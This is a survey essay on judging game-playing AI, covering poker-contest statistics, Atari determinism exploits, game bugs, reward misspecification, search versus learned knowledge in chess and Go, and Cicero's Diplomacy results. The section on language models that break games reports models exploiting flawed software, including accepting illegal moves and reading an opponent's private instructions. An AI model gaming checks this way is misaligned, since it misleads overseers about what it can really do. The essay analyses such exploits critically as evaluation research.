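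The $3,050 between first and second place is about 4 big blinds per 100 hands (bb/100). Using Burch and colleagues' standard deviation of 13 big blinds per hand, the standard error is about 21 bb/100 for each model's win rate and roughly 30 for the difference between two models. The true standard errors could be larger, because tbreak's *OpenAI o3 wins AI poker tournament* reports starting stacks of $100,000, so a player could lose thousands of big blinds in a single hand. We therefore can't tell from the contest which of the top three models was best.

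Other contests have similar problems:

- In Ohanian (2026), in *LLM Poker Arena*, six models played 1,000-hand matches against each other. GPT-5.2 won by 143 bb/100, but the standard error for a single match is about 41. Folding every hand costs at most 75 bb/100 in a two-player game, so a margin this large mainly suggests terrible opponents.
- Vals AI's *Poker Agent* had 17 models play 20,000 hands at ten-seat tables. If they shared the seats equally, each played about 12,000 hands, for a standard error of around 12 bb/100.
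- *Poker Arena* ran 50 sessions of 1,000 hands with seven models. It also scores nine separate skills, such as choosing bet sizes, because a single total can hide very different strengths.

The biggest contest was on Kaggle Game Arena, a Google platform where models compete at games. *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026) announced a two-player tournament, ending on 4 February 2026, for the top eight models on the platform's poker leaderboard. *Gaming tournament going on between AI versions* (Big Al, 2026) reproduces an interview title that puts the total at 900,000 hands. If ten models shared these equally in two-player matches, each would have played 180,000, and its win rate would have a standard error of about 3 bb/100. That is enough to separate models whose win rates differ by 10 bb/100, but not those that differ by only 1 or 2.

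Provost and colleagues got more informative results from fewer hands by using AIVAT and giving every model the same opponent, a specialised program that approximates an equilibrium. Each model played 5,000 hands, and all of them lost. GPT-5.3 did best, at −16 bb/100 with an uncertainty of 3, followed by GPT-5.4 at −17.8 with an uncertainty of 3.7. These two are too close to rank, but both did clearly better than Gemini 3.1 Pro, at −30.8, and far better than GPT-4, at −136.2. A player that folded whenever it could not check scored −64.6. The results are from March 2026, so newer models may do better.

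The losses probably understate the models' weaknesses. GPT-5.3 misread its own cards in about 2% of hands, for instance by treating two cards of different suits as if they were the same suit. Before the shared cards appeared, it also re-raised only with its very best hands, so an observant opponent could have folded whenever it did. The specialised program doesn't adapt to its opponents, so it did not take advantage of this. This kind of test can miss large weaknesses. An older program, Hyperborean 2009, lost to Cepheus by only 1.9 bb/100, but a perfect opponent could have won 44 bb/100 from it.

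### Narrow calculation or reasoning under uncertainty?

John von Neumann, who founded modern game theory, thought bluffing made poker more like real life than chess is. In a conversation that Bowling and colleagues quote, he described real life as "asking yourself what is the other man going to think I mean to do". Kelly similarly presents poker as a test of "quantifying uncertainty".

Before acting, Pluribus calculates how likely it would have been to reach the current situation with each possible hand, then computes a strategy for all of them, including those it doesn't hold. Otherwise its bets would give away its cards. Language models often fail at this step. Provost and colleagues found that they seem to consider one hand at a time. *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* also reports a "knowing–doing" gap, in which models' actions depart from their own reasoning.

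A poker program faces unusually well-defined uncertainty. The rules fix the cards in the deck, the legal actions and the exact probability of each deal, and the program can practise against itself as often as its computers allow. It doesn't have to account for whether an opponent is tired, has misunderstood the rules or wants something other than chips. Pluribus plays the same strategy against everyone, so its bluffs don't depend on judgements about its opponents.

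Brown and Sandholm reply that the methods behind Libratus use no expert knowledge of poker and could apply to negotiation or cybersecurity. Bowling and colleagues add that related methods might help with medical decisions. This is a good argument that the methods are general, but a weaker one that the programs are. A person has to describe each new problem as a game, with its possible actions and payoffs, and run the calculation again. Once the game is specified, though, choosing well without knowing the opponent's cards is real reasoning under uncertainty, even if a computer does it by adding up regrets.

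## How do programs exploit regularities in game software?

Many video games have no randomness, so a program could win them by memorising a list of moves, which wouldn't work in poker because the cards change with every hand. The Atari 2600, a home console from 1977, had no source of random numbers. So in almost all of its games, what happens next depends only on the current state of the game and what the player does with the joystick.

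Games like this are deterministic, so the same actions from the same starting point always give the same result. A program that finds a high-scoring sequence of actions can replay it without looking at the screen and get the same score every time. People can't do this because they can't press the buttons at exactly the same moments twice. Watson also exploited a regularity when it searched for Daily Doubles, but it could only estimate where they were likely to be.

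### The Brute

Much research on Atari games uses the Arcade Learning Environment, which runs dozens of them on an emulator, software that imitates the console. A program normally sees the screen, chooses one of 18 joystick actions and receives points as its reward. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) explains that the aim is to test general competence, so a program should do well in as many games as possible without information specific to any of them.

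Some of the same researchers wrote a program called the Brute specifically to exploit the emulator's determinism:

1. The Brute stores every sequence of actions it has tried as a path through a branching tree, with the points that each action earned.
2. After each game, it works backwards along the path. It values each action at the points it earned plus the value of the best known continuation.
3. In the next game, it follows the most valuable path found so far, with an occasional random action in case something better turns up.

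Suppose the best sequence so far earns 300 points, and a random action halfway through leads to a final score of 350. The Brute then follows the new sequence. In a deterministic game, it needs to try each action only once at each point in the tree because the result never changes. It also stores what appeared on the screen, but this adds no information because the actions alone determine what appears.

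Machado and colleagues compared the Brute with two programs that learn to respond to what is on the screen. DQN, from DeepMind, uses a neural network, and Sarsa is a simpler method that uses a hand-designed description of the shapes displayed. After 50 million frames, or nearly ten days of play at normal speed, the Brute had the highest score in two of five games. In Space Invaders, it scored more than twice as much as DQN. The Brute did even better in an earlier comparison that used a different procedure, beating the best of the learning programs in 45 of 55 games.

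### Sticky actions

Machado and colleagues proposed a small change called sticky actions. On every frame, the emulator repeats the previous action with some probability, usually 0.25, instead of taking the program's new one. The game stays the same, unlike in tests that alter Atari games to see what a program has learned.

Suppose a memorised sequence needs 20 changes of action, each on an exact frame. Each change happens on time with a probability of 0.75, so the chance that all 20 do is

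0.75^20 ≈ 0.0032, or about 0.3%

The sequence would therefore run unchanged only about once in 315 attempts. Repeating the previous action cannot alter it on frames where the action stays the same.

The delay should hardly affect a player who watches the screen. It averages 0.25/0.75, or a third of a frame, which is less than 6 milliseconds. Delays of three frames or more happen on fewer than 2% of changes, and the player can correct for them.

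Machado and colleagues trained and scored all three programs again with sticky actions:

| Game | Brute, normal | Brute, sticky | Sarsa, normal | Sarsa, sticky | DQN, normal | DQN, sticky |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 4,173 | 3,411 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 2,098 | 1,851 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.1 | 31.8 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,340 | 1,204 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
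| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 723 | 583 | 673 | 687 |

The Brute lost 96% of its score in Asterix and 90% in Space Invaders, the two games it had been best at. It had the chance to learn under the new conditions, but every repeated action led to a different branch of its tree, so it rarely saw the same situation twice. DQN lost 11% in Asterix and stayed within 3% of its original score in the other games. Sarsa lost between 10% and 19% in four of the five games.

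Researchers had already tried less disruptive ways to prevent memorisation, such as making the program wait for a random number of frames before it starts. This has no effect in Freeway, and other games are still deterministic once play begins, so programs like the Brute continue to do well. Replacing some actions with random ones can interfere too much, even when a program is playing well. In Q*bert, where the player hops around a pyramid of cubes, one wrong jump can lose a life.

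Sticky actions also affect some programs that don't memorise anything. *Dopamine* (2018), a paper on research tools, reports that they usually lower the scores of both DQN and its successor Rainbow, though Rainbow stays ahead. In *Curiosity in Hindsight* (2022), a program that explored by seeking out what it could not predict stopped discovering new rooms in the game Montezuma's Revenge as soon as sticky actions were turned on. The random repeats were themselves unpredictable, which seems to have made the program's measure of novelty useless. A revised version that allowed for such randomness explored most of the rooms. A large drop in score therefore shows that a program depended on determinism somewhere, but not that it had memorised the game.

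### Go-Explore with and without determinism

Montezuma's Revenge is one of the hardest Atari games for programs because a player may have to make hundreds of precise moves between rewards. By 2018, the best learning programs averaged about 11,500 points. *Go-Explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2019) took a different approach, which began by exploiting determinism as openly as the Brute had.

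Go-Explore kept an archive of the situations it had reached, which it told apart by shrinking each screen to a grid of 11 by 8 grey squares. It repeatedly picked a situation from the archive, restored the emulator to that exact moment, and tried up to 100 random actions. If they led to a new situation, it added that to the archive. A person could do much the same by saving the game before every difficult jump and reloading after each failure.

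This stage used no neural network and learned no skill in the usual sense. It still completed the first level in 57 of 100 runs, each lasting 1.2 billion frames, or about 230 days of play at normal speed. It produced a list of joystick commands that even a few sticky actions would have ruined.

Ecoffet and colleagues first announced their results after testing only with random waits at the start, which set off a debate about whether the method was legitimate. For the full paper, they added sticky actions to the second stage, in which a neural network learned to play from the screen. The network started near the end of a recorded game and practised until it could match the recorded score from there, then repeated this from earlier and earlier points until it reached the beginning. Training on a single recording worked in only 40% of attempts, but all five attempts with ten recordings succeeded.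 The resulting networks averaged 43,763 points with sticky actions, compared with 34,900 for a human expert.

The final players had clearly learned more than a list of commands, but they could not have done so without the saved games. Ecoffet and colleagues argue that this is acceptable because robots also train mostly in simulators, which engineers can make deterministic, and because what matters is whether the finished robot works reliably. Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, prefer to train and test under the same conditions, which they consider closer to realistic tasks. Ecoffet and colleagues have the better argument if the aim is to judge how well the finished program plays. But general intelligence includes learning from limited experience, and people can't return to any moment and try again thousands of times, as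 these programs did.

A later version, described in *First return, then explore* (2020), gives some idea of how much the saved games helped. Ecoffet and colleagues trained one program that could restore the emulator to a saved state and another that had to play its way back to each situation, with randomness throughout. Both received extra information about the game, such as which room they were in.

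| Game | Previous best | Playing back, random throughout | Restoring the emulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 11,618 | 97,728 | 1,731,645 |
| Pitfall | 0 | 20,093 | 102,571 |

All of these scores come from tests with sticky actions. Restoring the emulator multiplied the score by about 18 in one game and 5 in the other, though the true effect may be smaller because the version that played its way back was still improving when training ended. Even without saved games, that version did far better than any earlier program tested with sticky actions. Much of Go-Explore's success therefore came from returning to promising places before exploring further, which doesn't require the game to be deterministic.

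### A bug worth a million points

Some exploits depend on mistakes in a game's code. In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) trained programs by making random changes to a neural network and combining the versions that scored best. In Q*bert, one program finished the first level and then started jumping from cube to cube, apparently at random. For reasons the researchers could not work out, the game did not advance to the next level. The cubes started to blink, and the score rose to almost 1 million.

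This program averaged 263,242 points over 30 test games, about 16 times as many as the next best of the three programs trained in the same way. The other two averaged 16,673 and 5,137. But in most games the program failed to trigger the bug. It scored low in 22 of the 30, so nearly all of its average came from the other eight. Only a short random wait at the start varied between games, which suggests that the bug required very exact timing.

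Go-Explore also found a bug in Montezuma's Revenge. A particular sequence of actions lets the player stay indefinitely in a treasure room where valuable gems keep appearing. Of the 57 runs that completed the first level, 51 got their highest score this way. Ecoffet and colleagues removed the recordings that used the bug before training the final players, so those players' score of 43,763 points doesn't depend on it.

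Bugs can also hold programs back. Toromanoff and colleagues found that Battle Zone sometimes froze and stayed frozen even after 20 hours of random actions. In Asterix, the score returned to zero when it reached 1 million, so a nearly perfect player could end up with a lower score than a weaker one.

### Rewards that miss the point

A program can also get a high score without playing the game properly even when the software works as intended. For example, in the boat-racing game CoastRunners, players earn points by hitting targets along the course. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a program that found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. It crashed into other boats, caught fire and never finished the race, but scored about 20% more than human players.

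Sticky actions would probably not have helped much here, because the boat did not need a perfect sequence of moves and could presumably have steered back into its circle after a small slip. The problem was that OpenAI had assumed points would measure success in the race. The program scored well while failing at the race, and someone who saw only a table of scores would not have known it was failing.

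The researchers' own changes to the reward can have the same effect. Many programs that learn Atari games count every reward as one point, however large, because this makes training more stable across games. Toromanoff and colleagues found that their program learned to avoid strikes in Bowling because knocking the pins down a few at a time earned more of these one-point rewards.

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026) distinguishes flawed rewards from flawed environments, and StarCraft II provides an example of each. In a set of small battles used to train programs, researchers rewarded damage to the enemy, including damage to energy shields that slowly recharge. The programs learned to spare weakened enemies until their shields recharged so they could damage the shields again. In other experiments, without rewards for damage, the programs learned to run out of the area where they controlled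 their units, at which point StarCraft II's built-in computer player took over and fought for them. Their results kept improving, and the researchers thought the programs were learning to fight.

The first problem calls for a better reward and the second for a change to the software, but the two kinds of problem overlap. The researchers stopped the built-in player from taking over, but they could instead have penalised the programs for leaving the area. In both cases, they discovered the problem only by watching the games.

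### Better than which humans?

A program can play an Atari game properly and still have a misleading score if the human it is compared with is weak. Researchers usually convert scores to percentages, so that random play is 0% and a standard human score is 100%:

normalised score = (program − random) / (human − random)

The standard human scores come from early work on DQN, and Toromanoff and colleagues describe them as those of a beginner. Across 58 games, they found a median human world record of about 4,400%, where the standard human score is 100%. Rainbow's published median was about 200%, so it looked twice as good as a human but was far below the best human players.

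When Toromanoff and colleagues used the human world records as the 100% mark, Rainbow's median score fell to 2.8%, and it beat the record in only three games. They had also retrained Rainbow with sticky actions and other stricter rules, but this lowered its score much less than the change of human baseline did. With a 30-minute limit on each game, Rainbow's median against the records was 4.2% under its original conditions and 2.6% under the stricter ones.

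Go-Explore scored 43,763 points in Montezuma's Revenge. That is about nine times the average human score of 4,753 and 25% more than the human expert's score, but less than 4% of the world record at the time, which was 1,219,200.

World records are also a somewhat unfair standard, because some of the dedicated players who set them kept a single game going for many hours, while most programs had to stop after 30 minutes. In easy games where a good player never dies, the score mostly measures how long the game lasts.

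Programs have improved a great deal since 2019. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) introduced MEME, which beat the standard human score in all 57 games of the usual set. But in a table in *Learnable Behavior Control* (2023), MEME beats the world record in only two of the first ten games alphabetically, and the paper's own program beats it in three. That program's score of 999,999 in Asterix counts as a failure because the record is 1,000,000, even though the game's score resets to zero at 1,000,000.

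### Language models that break the game

The programs described so far repeated whatever earned points, without recognizing that they were exploiting anything. Language models can read about a game's rules, inspect the software around it if they have access, and write down what they plan to do.

*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) measures how models behave in text games whose software can be exploited. One model playing the word-guessing game Wordle found a flaw that let it bypass the guessing. In Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs, another model found that the software accepted illegal moves and wrote that it could "cheat". In a bargaining game, a model read its opponent's private instructions and used them to decide what to offer.

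A win of this kind is almost no evidence of skill at guessing words or bargaining. It does show some ability to understand software, and the model that wrote about cheating could evidently identify which moves the rules forbade. Because these games exist to study such behaviour, they can't tell us how often models exploit flaws in ordinary play. But they show that a researcher who looks only at the final score may credit a model with a skill it never used. Dharna and colleagues argue that the general abilities of newer models can make this old problem worse.

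### When is an exploit a sign of ability?

Human speedrunners, who compete to finish video games as quickly as possible, also use glitches to walk through walls and skip whole levels, and other players admire them for it. They may spend months looking for a glitch and many more learning to perform it reliably. It would be inconsistent to praise them and dismiss every program that does something similar.

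DeepMind (2020) argues that finding an unexpected loophole is a good sign in a learning algorithm meant to achieve whatever goal it is given, because the algorithm has found a new way to do what its designers literally asked for. The designers are at fault for asking for the wrong thing.

Finding bugs is also useful. *GBQA* (2026) tests whether language models can explore games and report bugs in enough detail for an engineer to reproduce them. *Off-the-Shelf Autonomous Agents for Game Playtesting* (Maniar and Banatt, 2026) describes Buddy, a program built at the game company Riot Games that uses existing language models to play an unfamiliar 3D role-playing game. Buddy works out how to reach its goals without a walkthrough and reports the difficulties it meets.

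How much ability an exploit demonstrates depends largely on how the player found it. Go-Explore reached the treasure-room bug through hundreds of millions of frames of random actions, which demonstrates a thorough search but not an understanding of the game. A player that suspects a flaw after a few odd events and then designs an experiment to check is working much more like a good engineer.

It also matters whether the player can repeat the exploit when conditions change. The Q*bert program usually failed when the game started slightly differently, whereas a speedrunner who mistimes a jump can often recover and try again. Explaining the glitch, or finding a similar one in another game, would be even stronger evidence of understanding, and language models have an advantage over the older Atari programs in this respect.

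Even an impressive exploit is evidence of a different skill from the one the game was meant to test. For this reason, speedrunners keep separate rankings for runs with and without major glitches, such as walking through walls. Researchers could also report game scores separately for play with and without exploits.

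## How much do search and stored knowledge contribute?

Go-Explore could return to an earlier moment in an Atari game and try something else. Chess and Go programs do much the same before every move, but on an internal copy of the board. How well this search works depends on the program's stored knowledge: its way of judging positions, any openings and endgames in its memory, and whatever it learned in training.

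### Search on a tiny tree

Suppose White has two possible moves, and Black has two replies to each. A program scores the four resulting positions in pawns, with positive numbers favouring White:

| White's move | After Black's reply 1 | After Black's reply 2 | Value of the move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet move | +0.3 | +0.5 | +0.3 |
| Capture of a pawn | −4 | +1 | −4 |

Black will choose the reply with the lower score, so the quiet move is worth +0.3 and the capture is worth −4. A program that evaluated only its own move would have taken the pawn.

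Once the program has calculated that the quiet move guarantees +0.3 and that one reply to the capture leads to −4, it can skip the other reply, because the capture is already worse. This shortcut, called alpha-beta pruning, saves one evaluation out of four here and far more in a large tree.

Search passes scores up the tree, but the scores come from the program's knowledge. Search and knowledge can partly replace each other. A program that doesn't recognise a trapped knight may still avoid the trap if it searches far enough ahead to find the knight's capture.

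### Deep Blue's search and knowledge

Deep Blue, which beat Kasparov 3.5–2.5 in May 1997, contained 480 custom-built chess chips. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001) report in *Deep Blue* that it examined an average of 126 million positions per second in its longer searches during the match. At that rate, it would examine about 23 billion positions in three minutes. Schaeffer (2001), in *A Gamut of Games*, estimates that a human player examines two positions per second, or 360 in the same time.

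Even so, in three minutes Deep Blue could examine every line only about 12 half-moves deep (six moves by each side). It followed some lines much further, up to about 40 half-moves, mainly when one side had few reasonable replies. Campbell and colleagues chose this design because strong human players can calculate further ahead than any program that searches every line equally. One of Deep Blue's predecessors had lost a correspondence match to Mike Valvo, who had clearly searched deeper.

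Deep Blue judged positions by adding up the values of about 8,000 patterns, most of which its makers had written and tuned by hand. For example, a rook is usually more valuable when no pawn from its own side blocks its path. Deep Blue gave a blocked rook about half the usual bonus if the pawn might soon move aside by capturing something. Campbell and colleagues say this rule was critically important in the second game.

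Deep Blue could also draw on three stores of chess knowledge:

- **Opening book:** about 4,000 positions, which grandmasters had selected by hand. None of the preparation aimed specifically at Kasparov came up in the match.
- **Extended book:** statistics from 700,000 grandmaster games. Moves that strong players had often chosen, or had recently won with, received a bonus of up to half a pawn. If one move's bonus was far larger than the others, Deep Blue could play it without searching.
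- **Endgame tables:** the correct result for every position with five or fewer pieces, and for some with six. Only the fourth game came close to needing them, and the chips already knew enough to recognise the draws that could have arisen.

Campbell and colleagues conclude that the endgame tables were not critical. They give no similar assessment of the extended book, which did influence how Deep Blue played its openings.

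### Did speed or chess knowledge beat Kasparov?

The July 1997 magazine column *So IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov* argued that the project had always depended on exploiting "a computer's most abundant resource: speed". The project's first machine, in 1986, examined 50,000 positions per second, and Deep Blue was about 2,500 times as fast. However, Hsu (1999), in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips*, described each chip's speed as important but secondary.

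An earlier version of Deep Blue lost to Kasparov 4–2 in 1996. Before the rematch, IBM more than doubled the number of chips, but the team thought the search was already good enough and spent most of its time improving how Deep Blue evaluated positions. The two matches can't show which change mattered more.

Smaller versions provide a slightly better comparison. In 1996 and 1997, the team tested 24-chip versions against grandmasters. The 1996 version scored 2.5 points in six games, and the 1997 version scored 3 in four, although its chips were only about 25% faster. This suggests that better chess knowledge helped, but ten games against different opponents can't prove it.

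Deep Blue also gained less from its hardware than the number of positions it searched suggests, because many chips searching at once do work that a single chip would have avoided. Campbell and colleagues estimate that the full machine was only 8% to 12% efficient, so its 480 chips did roughly the work of 40 to 60 chips with no waste. They credit the win to a combination of search, chess knowledge and other factors, but nobody has measured how much each contributed.

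### AlphaGo Zero without search

According to *Latent Planning via Embedding Arithmetic* (2025), later engines learned to judge positions instead of using hand-written rules, while their search methods changed much less. A learned network can also suggest moves by itself, so researchers can switch off the search and see how well the program still plays.

AlphaGo Zero learned Go entirely from self-play. Its neural network gives each legal move a probability and estimates who will win. It uses a method called Monte Carlo tree search:

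1. The program follows a line of moves through the tree, favouring moves that have done well so far, that the network considers likely, or that it has rarely tried.
2. When it reaches a new position, the network evaluates it.
3. The program uses the result to update the average score of every move along that line.
4. After many repetitions, it chooses a move according to how often it has explored each one.

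*Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) explains that search may reveal a strong reply to a move that looked good at first. Training then teaches the network to predict the moves the search preferred, so the next search starts from better guesses.

In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues rated AlphaGo Zero at 5,185 Elo with five seconds of search per move, and the same network at 3,055 without search. By the standard formula, a gap of 2,130 points means that the network alone would score about one point in 200,000 games against the version with search, though the formula is hardly reliable for gaps this large.

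The network alone was still a strong player, rated only 89 points below the version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion, Fan Hui, in 2015, which used search and was rated 3,144. *truth from zero* (2017) puts the full AlphaGo Zero more than 1,500 points above the best humans, which would place the best humans below 3,700. Search therefore seems to have turned a strong player into one far beyond any human, although ratings of people and programs can only be compared approximately.

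Even these figures understate how much search contributed. The network had learned from 29 million games in which a search guided every move, and when Silver and colleagues switched search off, it kept much of what those searches had found.

### Chess without search

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained a network on the results of search. They took positions from 10 million online games and had Stockfish 16, a leading chess engine, evaluate every legal move for 50 milliseconds. The resulting 15.3 billion evaluations would have taken a single computer about 24 years. The network learned to predict Stockfish's evaluations and played the move it predicted would score highest.

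They also tested two programs that had learned through self-play: AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo Zero that plays several board games, and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program based on it. These are their Elo ratings from the same tournament:

| How the program chose moves | AlphaZero | Leela Chess Zero |
|---|---|---|
| The network picked a move directly | 1,777 | 2,292 |
| The network compared the positions one move ahead | 1,992 | 2,418 |
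| Search with 400 simulations | 2,470 | 2,858 |

Search raised Leela's rating 440 Elo points above the better of its two results without search. That gives it an expected score of about 93% against the version without search. AlphaGo Zero gained much more from search, but the games, the opponents and the amount of search were all different.

The network that learned from Stockfish was rated 2,299, which was 412 points below Stockfish with the same 50 milliseconds per move. It could not have done this well by memorising positions, because games soon reach positions nobody has played before. It also solved 95.4% of a set of chess puzzles, although only 1.33% of their starting positions had appeared in its training data.

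Ruoss and colleagues describe their network as a grandmaster-level player because it reached a rating of 2,895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess. Against other programs there, it reached only 2,299. The researchers suggest that people may resign lost positions where programs would keep playing, that programs may punish mistakes more severely, or that the two groups' ratings may not be comparable.

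The network also had some help from search in these games. In completely winning positions, it sometimes switched between different ways to win without finishing the game. So when its five best moves all appeared to have more than a 99% chance of winning, the researchers used Stockfish to choose among them. This only helped the network finish games it was already winning.

Newer networks are stronger. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) trained one on games that Leela had played with search. It was rated 2,374 when it picked moves directly and 2,466 when it compared positions one move ahead, on a scale that fixes the earlier network's rating at 2,299. Adding it to the full Leela engine, which still uses search, raised the engine's strength by more than 100 points. Versions of Leela with this kind of network won three tournaments that included Stockfish.

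In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) tried to improve the same network through self-play without search, but their best version gained only 17 ± 8 points. They also found that the original network solved 99.9% of forced checkmates when mate was one move away, 77% at four moves and 58% at five, so looking ahead becomes more valuable as the solution gets longer.

Miłosz and colleagues avoid calling such networks grandmasters because nobody has tested them in games with long thinking times. They also found that puzzles are a poor substitute for games. A version trained only on puzzles solved 96.8% of them, up from 93.9%, but was about 260 Elo points weaker in games.

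The benefit of search also depends on how much a program searches. In *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (2024), a language model trained on board games gained 68 rating points at chess from a search of 100 simulations. After that, each doubling of the search added roughly the same number of points.

"Searchless" means only that no separate program tries out moves. The network may still have learned to look ahead in a limited way. Earlier research found that one of Leela's networks represents future moves internally while it evaluates a position. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) examined puzzles that this network appeared to solve partway through its calculation before switching to a safer but wrong move. When they weakened its preference for safety, it solved 71.7% of these puzzles.

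### Did Cicero win by negotiating?

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players control European powers and compete for territory. They can make alliances and promises between turns, but they don't have to keep them. Meta's program Cicero, introduced in 2022, used a planning system to choose its moves and a language model to write messages based on those plans. In an online league, it scored more than twice the average for human players.

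Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, tested whether Cicero's messages explained its success. They ran 180 games, each with seven copies of Cicero, only three of which could send messages. The messages were normal in 60 games, limited to discussion of moves in another 60, and replaced with random messages from old games in the last 60.

The type of message made little difference. Messages about moves worked best, but they gained only 0.2 more supply centres than random messages, with a 95% interval from −0.5 to 0.9. A player's starting country mattered much more, as playing as France instead of Russia gained 2.8 supply centres.

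Copies of Cicero might be hard to persuade, so the researchers also ran 24 games with two to four people and Cicero in the other seats. Cicero won 20, but it filled 99 of the 168 seats, so it would have won about 14 games if every player had been equally good. Luck alone would produce 20 or more wins only about 1% of the time, so Cicero was probably the better player, but by less than it appears from the 20 wins.

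People were nevertheless more persuasive than Cicero. Wongkamjan and colleagues asked players for their intended moves before each discussion and checked whether they later switched to a move that someone had suggested. People succeeded in 21.1% of their attempts to persuade other people, compared with 10.9% for Cicero. Cicero seemed to break its promises to people less often than people broke promises to each other, although about half of the broken promises flagged by the detection software were false alarms.

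These results make it unlikely that Cicero won by negotiating better than its opponents, but they don't show that its messages were useless. The participants knew they were playing against a computer and became good at identifying it, which may have made them trust it less. The original league players had not been told. The researchers also never tested Cicero with weaker planning, so they attributed its wins to strategy mainly by ruling out communication.

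Other evidence supports their conclusion. Dharna and colleagues quote Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who helped develop Cicero, as saying that Diplodocus, another Meta program that plays without messages, "really pushed the skill ceiling" of that version of the game. *DipLLM* (2025) uses Cicero as a leading opponent in games without messages. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) attributes Cicero's success mainly to strategy and suggests that special training in communication may matter less than researchers had thought.

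### Is calculation a sign of intelligence?

Cicero received credit for a human skill that probably did not win its games, but critics dismissed Deep Blue's play as brute force that revealed nothing about intelligence. Canaan and colleagues cite a backgammon analyst who drew a similar distinction before Deep Blue's match, calling TD-Gammon "smart" because it learned much as people do and chess programs "dumb" because they only calculated faster.

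A person who can examine only 360 positions in three minutes must be very good at deciding which ones matter. Deep Blue could examine 23 billion in that time, so it could find the same move with much less of this judgement. The critics are right about this difference in efficiency, but "brute force" is a poor description of Deep Blue because it also relied on thousands of patterns and chose which lines to follow further.

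Deep Blue's defenders can reply, as Canaan and colleagues do, that discounting all calculation would rule out every program, even AlphaGo Zero's network without search. This is a good answer to anyone who rejects all calculation, but it doesn't address the narrower objection that Deep Blue needed to examine billions of positions. A program could avoid that objection by playing well with much less search, as AlphaGo Zero's network did.

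Grandmasters earn praise for calculating far ahead, which shows that calculation is a legitimate part of chess skill. But it doesn't necessarily demonstrate the same abilities in a person and a machine. A person has to keep the changing position in mind and choose a few lines to follow, while a computer can copy the board perfectly any number of times.

Both sides often confuse how a program works with how general its abilities are. Deep Blue found its moves by searching an enormous number of positions. It had no ability outside chess because its chips could generate only chess moves and its stored patterns described only chess positions, not because it used search. The network that learned from Stockfish plays without search and is just as limited to chess.

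Search is one of the more general parts of these programs. AlphaZero used much the same method to beat leading programs at chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, but it needed separate training for each game. People supplied AlphaZero with tree search and the rules, and Canaan and colleagues cite the researcher Gary Marcus, who points out that it could not have discovered either for itself.

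## Where do learned patterns stop working?

AlphaGo Zero's network could play strong Go without search because it had learned patterns from 29 million games. But training rewards a pattern only for working in the positions that come up during training. In the video game Pong, two players hit a ball back and forth with paddles, and the built-in opponent moves its paddle up and down to follow the ball. The height of the opponent's paddle is therefore a good guide to the height of the ball, and in ordinary Pong, a program that follows the paddle can score about as well as one that follows the ball.

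*HackAtari* (2024) introduced a collection of altered Atari games, including a version of Pong called Lazy Enemy, in which the opponent stands still after returning the ball. Programs trained on ordinary Pong relied heavily on the opponent's position, and they played worse when its movements changed. The change should hardly matter to a player who watches the ball, which behaves as before.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) explains that methods for highlighting the parts of the screen that influence a network did not reveal the problem. These methods marked the ball and both paddles, which looked like sensible play. The researchers discovered the problem only by changing the game.

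### Easier games, lower scores

An earlier test used Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy bricks. *Schema Networks* (2017) compared A3C, a standard reinforcement learning program, with one that learned explicit rules about cause and effect, such as what happens when the ball hits a brick. A3C trained on ordinary Breakout and then played altered versions, such as one with a wall in the middle, without further training. It did worse than the rule-learning program in every version, even though its results were an average of its best two training attempts out of five, while the other program's results included all five. But A3C had trained on only 200,000 frames, so it may not have learned even the original game very well.

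Blüml and colleagues tested programs, most of which they downloaded already trained. The programs had trained on 200 million frames per game with sticky actions, so they could not have relied on memorised action sequences. The researchers made most of the games easier, since a program might fail at a harder game just from lack of skill. In Freeway, where a chicken crosses a busy road, they stopped all the cars. In Kangaroo, they removed the monkeys and the falling coconuts.

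Game-playing programs usually did worse when the games were altered. On 15 games with one change each, a program called IMPALA lost more than half of its score above random play in ten of them. The other standard programs, including DQN, generally lost even more. IMPALA started out so strong that its average score across a larger set of altered games was still above the level of expert humans.

About 130 people took the same kind of test. Each practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the original and the altered version for 15 minutes each. Their scores rose on the altered version in 13 of the 15 games. Scores fell slightly in Bank Heist and more clearly in Ms. Pac-Man, where the change was a new maze. The programs' scores in Ms. Pac-Man fell much further.

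The experiment exaggerates the contrast in two ways. First, Blüml and colleagues chose these 15 changes partly because most of the programs did badly on them, so the drops are larger than a random selection would produce. Every program still did worse on average in the larger set. Second, the people could keep learning while they played the altered game, whereas the programs' networks stayed fixed. Programs can learn Lazy Enemy Pong if they train on it, according to *HackAtari*, so the altered game is not too hard for them.

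Some programs did much better. SCoBots, which work from a list of the objects on the screen instead of its pixels and choose actions with decision trees, lost only about 20% overall. Changing the colours hardly affected programs that received objects, but many changes to how a game worked still affected them.

### Why self-play leaves gaps

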